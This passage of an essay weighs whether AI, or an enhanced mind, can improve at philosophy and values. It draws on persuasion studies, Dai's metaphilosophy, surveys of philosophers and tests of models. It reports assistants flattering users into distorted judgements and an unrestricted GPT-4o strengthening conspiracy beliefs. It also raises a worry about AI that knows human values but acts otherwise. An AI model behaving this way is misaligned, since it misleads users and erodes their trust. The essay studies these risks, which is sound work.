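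These are counts of conversations that could have distorted someone's judgement, not of people whose judgement became worse. The researchers could not question the users or see what happened later. In a few cases, users seemed to have acted on what the assistant told them, and some regretted it, for example after sending a message that did not sound like them. Users rated the risky conversations higher than usual. They gave lower ratings than usual when they appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

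### Whether attack is easier than defence

Dai argued that manipulation is easier than defence because attackers can measure their success and defenders cannot. The experiments support the claim about attackers. Dezfouli's program could count how often players chose the target, and Hackenburg's models could learn from how far people's ratings moved. Both teams improved their methods of influence without needing a theory of what makes an argument good. The flattery studies support the claim about defenders. The obvious way for a defender to measure success is to ask users whether a conversation helped them, but users prefer the conversations that mislead them.

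But successful persuasion is not always bad for people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's evidence point by point. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. It lasted better than the political persuasion in Hackenburg's trials, perhaps because people who have learned why a piece of evidence is wrong do not easily forget it.

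A later study by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), ran experiments with 2,724 Americans. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at strengthening belief in a conspiracy theory as at weakening it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theories more positively than the one that argued against them. But a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less able to create them.

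On questions of fact, then, attack and defence look roughly equal, and the defender gains an advantage if someone can make the AI stick to the truth. Dai's asymmetry is more serious for values. In the conspiracy studies, the researchers already knew the right answer, so they could aim for it and measure how close people came. Nobody can do this for a question of values, such as how much a person should sacrifice for strangers.

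A rule against false statements would also miss much of the manipulation in these studies. Dezfouli's program misled players with real wins, and an assistant that tells a user "you were right to be angry" has made no checkable factual claim. A filter would have to judge intent or effect, and mistakes would be serious. Suppose one message in a hundred is manipulative, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those but also blocks 5 per cent of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would block 90 manipulative ones and 495 honest ones. About 85 per cent of the blocked messages would therefore be honest, and some might contain arguments that would have improved people's values.

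Dai saw a further disadvantage for people who are unsure what is right. If they hope to learn, their AI has to let good arguments through, and some bad ones will come with them. An AI serving someone with simple, fixed goals can block every argument against those goals without losing anything its user cares about. This implies that a fanatic would be better protected than an open-minded person in a long contest of persuasion, though none of these experiments tested the idea.

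## Why philosophy lacks an agreed method, and what that means for scaling a mind

An open-minded person who lets arguments in still has to tell the good ones from the bad. Arithmetic has rules for this, and much of science has experiments. For questions of value, people rely on a way of thinking that nobody has fully described. This is a problem for any plan to make people wiser by making their minds more powerful:

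1. When people's values give a wrong answer in an unfamiliar situation, or no answer, the main thing that could repair them is reflection.
2. Reflection about values is largely philosophical reasoning.
3. Nobody can specify what makes philosophical reasoning correct.
4. Making a mind better at something, and not just different, requires a standard of what counts as better.
5. So "the same mind, but better at philosophy" does not pick out one result.

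Suppose two teams offer to improve the country doctor. If both make her better at arithmetic, she will give the same answers whichever team she chooses. If both try to make her better at moral philosophy, one might make her better at building general theories and more willing to follow them against her gut feelings. The other might make her better at noticing differences between cases, which would make her trust theories less. The two improved doctors could then disagree about whether to sacrifice one patient to save five, and the original doctor would have no agreed way to tell which was the better philosopher.

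The third step could mean that a correct method exists but nobody has described it, or that no correct method exists. Being unable to describe a method is not always a serious problem. Most English speakers can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules, and teachers still help people write better. The conclusion follows only if people also cannot reliably recognise better philosophy.

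One commenter thought that an AI told to maximise goodness would work hard to improve its philosophy to find out what its user meant, and would keep its options open in the meantime. Keeping options open is sensible, but however hard the AI worked, it would still need a standard for recognising which changes to its thinking were improvements.

Few people in AI safety work on this. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described the positions of four people he knew. One expected the first advanced AI to create uploaded minds quickly and then leave philosophical questions to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy that he had been too busy to write up. The other two took the subject seriously but spent most of their time on something else. The plan to rely on uploaded minds assumes that people would do philosophy well with enough time and computing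 power, which is the point in dispute.

### What a proof has that a philosophical argument lacks

Each line of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take centuries, but checking a 10,000-line proof takes about 10,000 small steps, and a computer can do it even if no person understands the whole proof. People can therefore test a mind that is far better at mathematics than they are.

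Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps. Someone may object to any step in an argument, and someone else may object to that objection. To accept an argument with complete confidence, we would need to know that every objection has a good reply, that the reply survives every objection to it, and so on. If every argument had ten possible replies, a debate of ten rounds could go ten billion ways. Chess has a similar structure, which is why confirming that a move is the best can be as hard as finding it.

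In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), his main essay on the subject, Dai compared mathematics to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. He thought that any fixed number of rounds of debate might be too few to settle every philosophical question. One reader described philosophy as "weakly verifiable". Philosophers can make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up, but they never know for certain.

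Philosophy lacks an agreed method partly by definition. Once people agree on how to answer a question, they usually stop calling it philosophy, as happened with physics, which used to be called "natural philosophy". This makes philosophy look less productive than it has been. But it is not very reassuring about values, which people have argued about for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a method.

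### Philosophy as a slow way to answer any question

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established way to answer it. He thinks this gives people an advantage over machine-learning systems in unfamiliar situations. A person asked whether insects deserve moral concern can notice that their habits of thought don't cover the case, feel confused and start to reason. He expects that a learned system would give a more or less random answer.

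A reader replied that a good statistical learner also gets confused. If it starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and then sees 1,000 heads in a row, a single tail increases the spread of its estimate by about 40 per cent, which is a reason to gather more evidence before betting again. So noticing that something is wrong may not be unique to humans. But the learner can find out more about the coin by tossing it again, while it is unclear what anyone could observe to learn how much an insect's pain matters.

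Dai also suggests that philosophy may be a completely general but very slow method of solving problems. Someone could spend a lifetime on a philosophical question and still have little confidence in the answer. This slowness would explain how people can have a way to handle unfamiliar situations and still be unsafe in them. If technology changes the world in ten years and the relevant philosophy takes three hundred, the answers will come too late to help.

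One reader thought that philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking them into parts that a science can handle, but very bad at answering them. If so, more reflection might help people see their moral problems more clearly without solving any. Another reader disagreed, saying that philosophers propose plenty of answers but cannot convince one another.

Dai thinks philosophy is so slow that it is most useful for finding faster methods. People used it to work out how science should proceed, rather than to settle each scientific question. He hopes philosophers could do the same for philosophy itself. Some readers doubted this would be easier than ordinary philosophy. One expected that philosophers would have to solve many particular problems before they might find a few general procedures behind the solutions. Dai replied that a general method can come first. For example, someone who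 programs a computer with a good theory of decisions can use the computer to solve a complicated decision problem that they barely understand.

Greater intelligence alone might not make a mind good at philosophy. In 2010, Dai wondered why people can do philosophy at all, since our ancestors had no obvious need for it. He pointed out that a mind could be very intelligent and still be unable to question its own starting assumptions. For example, if a mind considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, no evidence will persuade it that it lives in some other kind of world. One reader objected that such a mind would still predict events as well as any human. That may be true, but a mind could predict events well without knowing what to value.

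### A machine that may revise its answer for ever

Dai used an idea from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) to show how a method can work without anyone knowing when it has worked. A general Turing machine is a theoretical computer that can change what it has already printed. Dai counts it as solving a problem if it settles on the right answer after a finite number of changes, even if it never stops running.

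Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain program will ever halt, meaning finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for every possible program and then stop. But Schmidhuber pointed out that a revising machine can always get to the right answer eventually. It first prints "never halts", then runs the program one step at a time and changes its answer to "halts" if the program finishes.

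| Steps so far | Answer if the watched program halts at step 1,000,000 | Answer if the watched program never halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "never halts" (wrong) | "never halts" (right) |
| 999,999 | "never halts" (wrong) | "never halts" (right) |
| 1,000,000 | "halts" (right) | "never halts" (right) |
| 1,000,000,000 | "halts" (right) | "never halts" (right) |

The machine changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. But its answers in the two cases are identical until step 1,000,000. Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because a program that has run for a billion steps may halt at step two billion. No one can have a general rule for how long to wait, because they could then wait that long and read off the answer, which would contradict Turing's proof.

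A faster machine would reach the millionth step sooner, but its owner would still not know whether "never halts" was the final answer. The same may be true of a doctor who thinks a thousand times faster. She would consider more arguments each year, and her current opinion might be closer to the truth, but neither she nor anyone else could tell whether the next argument would overturn it.

When the machine prints "halts", its owner knows the answer is final. Philosophers are worse off in this respect, because they can reopen any question. One of Dai's readers mentioned the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which he said had lasted 2,300 years before Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the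 time. The reader's history is simplified, since philosophers were never unanimous about knowledge, but the example shows how long a mistake can survive among intelligent people.

Schmidhuber also proved that no machine can correctly tell, for every revising program, whether its output will ever settle, even if the machine can keep revising its verdict forever. The theorem is about all programs taken together, so it does not rule out showing that a particular mind would settle on an answer. But showing this would require understanding how that mind works, and nobody understands human philosophical reasoning that well.

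The comparison also makes philosophy look more reliable than we know it to be. In the halting example, the machine's last answer is provably right. No one has proved the same about human reflection, and a person who has stopped revising their opinions may just be dogmatic.

### Why copying a philosopher's judgement may not be enough

If researchers cannot describe how a good philosopher thinks, they might train an AI to imitate one. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why this is difficult by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts. A philosopher proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and changes as a result. These changes affect what the philosopher later proposes and how they evaluate it. Dai calls what changes a hidden state because outsiders cannot observe it.

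Evaluation looks like the easiest part to copy. Researchers could have a philosopher rate thousands of arguments, train a model to predict the ratings, and then search by computer for the arguments the model rates highest. But a wide search favours overrated options, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000. Dai thought precautions might help with this, but he saw other problems.

A philosopher's ratings may be reliable only for the kinds of arguments that philosophers usually propose, and an automated search could produce very different ones. In 2019, Dai thought there was too little data to teach a machine how people come up with philosophical ideas. Current language models propose philosophical arguments fluently, so this may be less of an obstacle than he expected, but their arguments could still differ from those a person would reach.

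The hidden state is harder to copy. Imagine two philosophers who give 60 per cent of the weight to intuitions about particular cases and 40 per cent to general principles. They would rate every argument identically today, so a model trained on their ratings could not tell them apart. But suppose that in each round of reflection, the first cuts the weight she gives to intuitions by a tenth, while the second cuts the weight she gives to principles by a tenth. After ten rounds, the first gives intuitions 21 per cent of the weight and the second gives them 86 per cent. The model would still give intuitions 60 per cent, so it would represent neither philosopher.

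These numbers are invented. We might learn something about the hidden state from records of how people changed their minds over their careers. Dai accepted that copying only the evaluator might turn out well, but objected that nobody could be confident of this, especially in the long run, without a deeper understanding of philosophy.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan to improve the evaluator step by step. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, without requiring particular conclusions. The resulting systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and they often can. Many readers who could not have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that he was an excellent philosopher.

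On the podcast of Forethought, the research group that published the essay, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. One risk is that small changes in standards add up over many generations, as small changes in a person's values could over a very long life. Some changes might be improvements, but the human philosophers would have no independent way to tell which.

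### Williamson's view that philosophy is a science like others

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, denies that philosophy is so unusual. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an essay published on LessWrong in April 2026, summarises his position. He thinks philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, so theoretical physics may have more in common with philosophy than with experimental physics.

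Williamson also rejects the idea that philosophers mainly study words or concepts. Someone who studies knowledge is interested in knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird". He thinks progress comes more from small contributions by thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, than from a few visionaries. He usually defends these views by arguing that some supposed difference between philosophy and science is either unimportant or based on a mistake about one of them.

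If Williamson is right, AI that can do the work of scientists should also be able to do that of philosophers, because their methods overlap. Many copies of the AI could also work on small parts of a problem at once. For an enhanced human mind, the lack of a specified method would be no more worrying in philosophy than in biology. Nobody can fully specify what makes a biologist's reasoning correct, but most people would understand what it means to make someone a better biologist.

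Dai replied that mathematics and science have partial formal theories and philosophy has nothing like them. Logic and set theory describe what counts as a proof. Solomonoff induction describes an ideal way to learn from data, which is to consider every program that could have produced the data and give more weight to the shorter ones. Dai thinks understanding these fields better has helped people make faster progress in them and build AI that is good at them. He asked how Williamson would explain the difference if philosophy is just another science.

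This is a fair challenge, but it does not show that philosophers lack a working method. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before modern formal logic existed, and few scientists have used Solomonoff induction. A more important difference may be how easily people discover their mistakes. One reader of the essay thought that philosophers easily get stuck in wrong answers because contradictions are less obvious than in mathematics and nobody can test hypothetical cases against reality.

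Another critic replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of Williamson's claims and found that most of them still sounded plausible. This suggests that calling a subject a science tells us little about how reliable its methods are, though it doesn't refute Williamson, because the list left out his arguments. The essay concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

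Even if Williamson is right, someone would still have to choose which kind of philosophy a mind should get better at. The essay applies his view to analytic philosophy, which dominates English-speaking universities. Making a mind better at analytic philosophy may be a clear enough goal, but someone from another tradition could reasonably ask why it should be the goal.

### Looking for agreement among many models

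Researchers might not need to know the correct method if several different methods gave similar answers. A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with unseen examples of human reasoning. The models could reach different conclusions, as long as most of them rated an answer as acceptable and not leading to disaster, which is a much easier test than being correct.

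Dai thought this was considerably riskier than properly understanding philosophy or giving a group of experts a safe place to think without time pressure. The models might fail on whole classes of problems that no one had tested because no one yet knew they existed.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a more recent version, which he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions whose answers people can check, such as forecasts and math problems, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. Combining several of these systems could reduce the influence of any one system's quirks.

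Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. The same is true of agreement between a person's intuition and their reasoning. AI systems that learned from the same human writing would probably share some mistakes.

Tests on checkable questions also miss some differences that matter. Two systems could be equally good at chemistry and forecasting even though one cares much more about fairness than the other. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges a version of this problem when he grants that good reasoning might not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. He also suggests that superintelligent systems might avoid some common human errors, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

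This approach suggests using different methods to produce several enhanced versions of the same person. People would have some reason to trust the versions where they all agreed, but where they disagreed, it would be safer not to let any one of them make irreversible decisions. If the doctor's two improved versions both opposed torture but disagreed about sacrificing one patient to save five, they could still give useful advice about torture.

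### Whether a correct method exists

The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, commenting on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, thought it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. People may just follow habits they got from evolution and their surroundings. Another commenter suggested that equally powerful minds might differ freely in, among other things, their goals, the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence, and their rules for making decisions.

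Dai considered this a real possibility and wished more people would study it. It might also be true of only some areas of philosophy. In 2010 he had thought that mistakes about how to reason with probabilities were probably objective, but that objective truth in ethics either did not exist or was much harder to find.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids calling his goal "correct" philosophy because philosophical questions may have no uniquely right answer. Suppose people want to know whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. They might be able to extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways, none of them uniquely right. They could still care about doing it in their own way, even if they could not describe that way precisely. Teaching philosophy to an AI would then be more like bringing it up in a culture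 than teaching it mathematics.

If there is no correct method, someone will have to choose between the two improved versions of the doctor even if our understanding improves, and that choice will partly determine which values she ends up with. Using careful reflection to decide whether a change in values is corruption has the same problem, because two ways of reflecting could lead to opposite but equally legitimate conclusions.

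That would not make every way of reasoning equally good. Contradicting yourself or relying on false information is a mistake under any method. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that people could use their current standards to improve those same standards, much as programmers use a simple compiler, a program that translates code, to build a better one. This seems to describe well how people learn to think. But programmers can test whether the new compiler works. Also, people who started with different standards might each improve by their own standards and never agree.

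Carlsmith thinks people can make progress without first solving philosophy or finding a guaranteed way to solve it. They have always had to decide what to do next without knowing everything that would follow. Many mistakes about unusual cases also do little harm. If someone cares about living things, it may not matter much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer counts as alive, because the features that make it a borderline case may also make it less important.

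He makes an exception for manipulation. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, but have only a rough idea of what counts as manipulation. A very capable AI would constantly have to judge new cases, often without being able to ask its user. A greatly enhanced person talking to ordinary people would face the same problem.

In reply, Dai pointed out that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of them must be wrong. He saw two main options for AI developers. They could impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, or somehow have AI reproduce the whole range of human traditions, mistakes included. He found neither these options nor any compromise between them acceptable.

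### Whether sound thinking needs feedback from the world

Leahy also argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check their reasoning against reality. Physicists, for example, build particle accelerators because thinking alone is not enough. He expected building a company to clear up more of his confusion about philosophy than thinking hard on his own would, and said that good philosophy should make people stronger and more able to improve the world.

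Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever done it successfully. Leahy answered that running a company, debating people and often failing had taught him more about his own values than reading had. This is plausible, since people often find out what they care about when they have to give something up. But building a company rewards whatever makes the company succeed, so a ruthless founder could get excellent feedback and learn to be more ruthless.

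Another commenter proposed that philosophers borrow rules of thumb from areas where people can see their mistakes, such as betting. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so he will lose 20 pence whatever the weather. Philosophers turned such sure losses, known as Dutch books, into a general argument about how probabilities should fit together.

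The commenter thought that errors grow as philosophers move further from the areas where people have tested these rules. Dai doubted that this explained much of his own work on probability and decisions, because he could not identify any sufficiently detailed rules he had borrowed. If the commenter is right, though, a mind should not reason far beyond its experience.

That would be a serious limit on making minds faster. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment may have to wait a week to see whether the change works. If she thought a thousand times faster, the week would feel like 19 years. She could build an elaborate theory and revise her other beliefs to fit it before she got any evidence that she was wrong.

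In ethics, the doctor might wait for ever. Carlsmith notes that people can observe how moral opinions change and where they converge, but they can't learn from this whether the opinions are right. She can learn from experience that a policy she thought was kind makes people miserable, but not how much one person's misery should count against another's happiness. Extra speed would let her become much more certain about that without giving her any more evidence.

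## Surveys and experiments on philosophical judgement

Professional philosophers spend their careers on questions that would leave the doctor stuck, such as how much one person's misery should count against another's happiness. Their record gives some indication of what extra thinking might do for her. Researchers have asked philosophers what they believe, tested whether irrelevant details sway them, and checked whether experts on ethics behave better than other people.

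### What philosophers believe

In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers compare two surveys of their profession. In 2009 they put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and 931, about 47 per cent, replied. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments. The second survey had 100 questions, and 1,785 philosophers (23 per cent) answered at least 50.

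The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer in 2020. The rest gave other answers, and respondents could choose more than one.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes, 79.5 | It is mental, 6.6; we cannot know, 5.4 |
| Is there a God? | No, 66.9 | Yes, 18.9 |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes, 62.1 | No, 26.1 |
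| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9 | No, 32.1 |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtue, 37.0 | Duty, 32.1; consequences, 30.6 |
| Is it all right to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48.0 | No, 44.9 |
| Would you survive if a digital copy replaced your brain? | No, 54.2 | Yes, 27.5 |
| Are any flies conscious? | No, 38.4 | Yes, 34.5 |

Men and analytic philosophers were especially keen to answer extra questions, which affected some results. For example, 45 per cent of respondents said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they would not. But among those randomly assigned the question, 37 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no.

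Philosophers' views changed little over eleven years. At comparable departments, belief in objective moral truth rose from 56 to 60 per cent, and belief in God fell from 15 to 12.5 per cent. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm that philosophers seldom change their minds. However, these are net figures, so if fifty philosophers gave up a theory and fifty others adopted it, the surveys would show no change.

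### Whether philosophy makes progress

Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), argued from the 2009 results that philosophy has made less progress than the hard sciences. He measured progress by how far a field comes to agree on true answers to its big questions. His argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
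2. If they have not converged on answers as much, they have not converged on true answers as much.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly come to agree on falsehoods, which is unlikely. To support the first, Chalmers noted that only one view in the 2009 survey had more than 80 per cent support, and that on 23 of the 30 questions the leading view had less than 60 per cent. He admitted that measuring convergence would also require similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, so he compared two famous lists of problems instead. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set them in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

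Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers can nearly always reject a premise with few consequences. A mathematician who denies an axiom, or a physicist who denies a well-repeated measurement, loses the respect of the field. But a theist faced with the argument that a good and all-powerful God would prevent suffering can decide that God is not all-powerful and remain a theist. He calls the result "sophisticated disagreement", in which arguments eliminate crude versions of a theory and leave better-defended ones.

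He did think philosophers agree on many smaller and mostly negative points. One of his examples is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Gettier's counterexamples are supposed to have refuted that theory, and they are the best-known refutation in philosophy. But in the 2020 survey, 24 per cent of philosophers still accepted or leaned towards the theory, though some may have had an amended version in mind.

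Daniel Stoljar was more optimistic in *Philosophical Progress* (2017), arguing that philosophers have answered many big questions of the past and that we overlook this because new questions on the same topics have replaced them. Descartes, for instance, wondered how a mind could fit into a world where matter moves only when other matter pushes it. Physicists abandoned that picture of matter, so nobody needs to answer his question any more. Today's question about how brains produce consciousness sounds similar but is different.

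Stoljar is probably right that philosophers have answered more questions than the surveys suggest, since a survey of open questions leaves out the closed ones. In 2020, 42 per cent of philosophers surveyed thought their subject had made a lot of progress, 47 per cent a little and 4 per cent none. But the kind of progress Stoljar describes, in which philosophers eventually replace a question with a better one, is slow, and it offers little help to someone who has to decide next year whether to replace human brains with digital copies.

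### Why disagreement alone proves little

People can disagree while using the same correct method, so these figures don't show that philosophers lack one. Suppose two people update their beliefs by the standard rules of probability. One starts out 90 per cent confident of a theory and the other 1 per cent confident. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the theory is true. The first should now be about 99 per cent confident and the second about 9 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, and they would come to agree if they had enough evidence.

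Disagreement can also have social causes. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers divide big questions into smaller ones, as scientists do, but are very reluctant to take one another's answers for granted. If every chemist insisted on re-establishing the periodic table, chemistry would converge slowly too, however good its methods.

Who chooses to study a subject may also affect what its specialists believe. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78 per cent believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may convert people, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and Bourget and Chalmers say they cannot tell which from their data. This uncertainty also makes it hard to solve the problem by trusting specialists.

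Agreement would not prove that a method works either, since whole professions have agreed on errors. A more direct test is to change something that should not matter and see whether similar people still give the same answer.

### Order and framing

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people would divert the trolley but not push the man.

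Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers pairs of cases like these in different orders. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they reported that order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is worrying because people often use principles to correct their reactions to particular cases, and here the order of the cases had biased the choice of principles too.

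Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a test of framing. People chose between medical programmes described either by how many patients would live or by how many would die, with equivalent numbers in both versions. Philosophers were as susceptible to the framing as other academics. Making them pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect, nor did familiarity with the problem, a settled opinion about it, or expertise on that specific issue.

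The 2020 PhilPapers survey confirmed the order effect in a much larger sample. Among philosophers who took a side, 89 per cent would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 77.5 per cent if they saw the footbridge case first. (One table in the paper seems to have these figures reversed, but the text and another table make the direction clear.) The difference came almost entirely from philosophers who refused to push the man. After refusing, some apparently felt they should not divert the trolley either.

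Wanting to be consistent is part of reasoning well, but here it led people to different moral views depending on which case they considered first. This is a small, measured example of a feared problem, that careful reflection could lead to different conclusions if the arguments came in a different order.

The order effect may account for the largest change of mind in the surveys. Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys and took a side, the share who would not divert the trolley rose from about 8 to 14 per cent. The 2009 survey had no footbridge question. If half of these philosophers saw it before the trolley question in 2020, the order effect alone would account for the whole rise of about 6 points.

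But most philosophical opinions seem much steadier. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions in both orders and found no significant effect after allowing for the number of tests. They then checked all 9,900 possible comparisons. About one should have met their threshold by chance, and they found two that did, including the trolley effect.

This steadiness is only partly reassuring. A longtime atheist and a lifelong theist will each give the same answer whatever the previous question was, but they can't both be right. Order matters more when someone has to judge a case with strong considerations on both sides. An enhanced person with new powers would face many such cases and have few settled opinions to rely on.

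### How ethics professors behave

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether philosophical skill improves people's conduct. They compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters, and checked some of the answers against records or behaviour. The ethicists did not behave clearly better on any of these matters.

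Opinion and conduct differed most on eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of other professors.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got much the same result, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat. A controlled experiment also suggests that moral argument can sometimes change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had some students read and discuss an article on the ethics of eating meat, while others studied charitable giving. The share of campus food purchases containing meat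 fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. So a class can change behaviour a little, at least for a while, but a career in ethics doesn't seem to make people behave much better than their colleagues. Making the doctor a better moral philosopher might change her opinions much more than her conduct.

### Whether ordinary intuitions are stable

Philosophers often test theories against intuitions about particular cases, so it matters whether those intuitions vary between groups of people. An early experiment by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2001) suggested that students of East Asian descent were much more willing than Western students to count Gettier cases as knowledge. Larger studies did not reproduce the difference.

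Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, argues that this is typical. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Knobe later argued that intuitions are also surprisingly stable when people's surroundings change. A survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) partly fits his view. In every country, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man, but the share who accepted each act varied considerably between countries.

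Stich and Edouard Machery replied that Knobe's picture was badly misleading and that many studies do find differences between groups. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a pattern can be the same everywhere while its strength varies. Knobe's evidence counts against the idea that philosophical intuitions are arbitrary products of a local culture, but it does not show that they are correct. People everywhere see the moon as larger near the horizon, for example, even though its size does not change. The evidence also does not cover unfamiliar cases such as copied minds, which no culture has experienced.

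### How good AI models are at philosophy

Most research on AI's philosophical ability measures something easier than whether models reach the truth. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a newspaper column on ethics. The result is impressive, but people have also given high ratings to chatbots that flattered them.

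Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) tested consistency and found that several models were more sensitive to wording than people. Most tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so asking about the opposite choice could reverse their advice. Both studies used models much less advanced than those of late 2026, and newer ones may no longer have this fault.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, measuring skill with questions whose answers all experts accept and opinion with questions on which experts disagree. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one behind. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions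 were more sympathetic to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box. By contrast, Bourget and Chalmers found that decision theorists favour taking both boxes more than other philosophers do. If skill reliably led to the right answer, skilled people and skilled models should lean the same way.

People who use the models for philosophy report that they are helpful. Rob Wiblin lists "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy" among the topics of an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One of his reasons is that humans have philosophical knowledge even though evolution never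 selected for it, so developers who aim for it directly should do better. His example is that the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, is one-third. In the 2020 survey, only 28 per cent of the philosophers who answered that question agreed with him. He may well be right, but the example shows how hard it is to establish that humans have the knowledge his argument assumes.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He worries more about its disposition, meaning whether it will reason that way when it has to extend an idea such as honesty to a new case. A superintelligent system could know how people would extend the idea and still do something else. The ethicists who disapproved of eating meat but ate it anyway had a related problem. Carlsmith adds that when AI gains this capability also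 matters, because people will rely on earlier, weaker systems for important work.

### Progress that can be checked and progress that can't

Mathematics shows how fast AI can advance when checking is easy. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is part of the eighth problem on Hilbert's list. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

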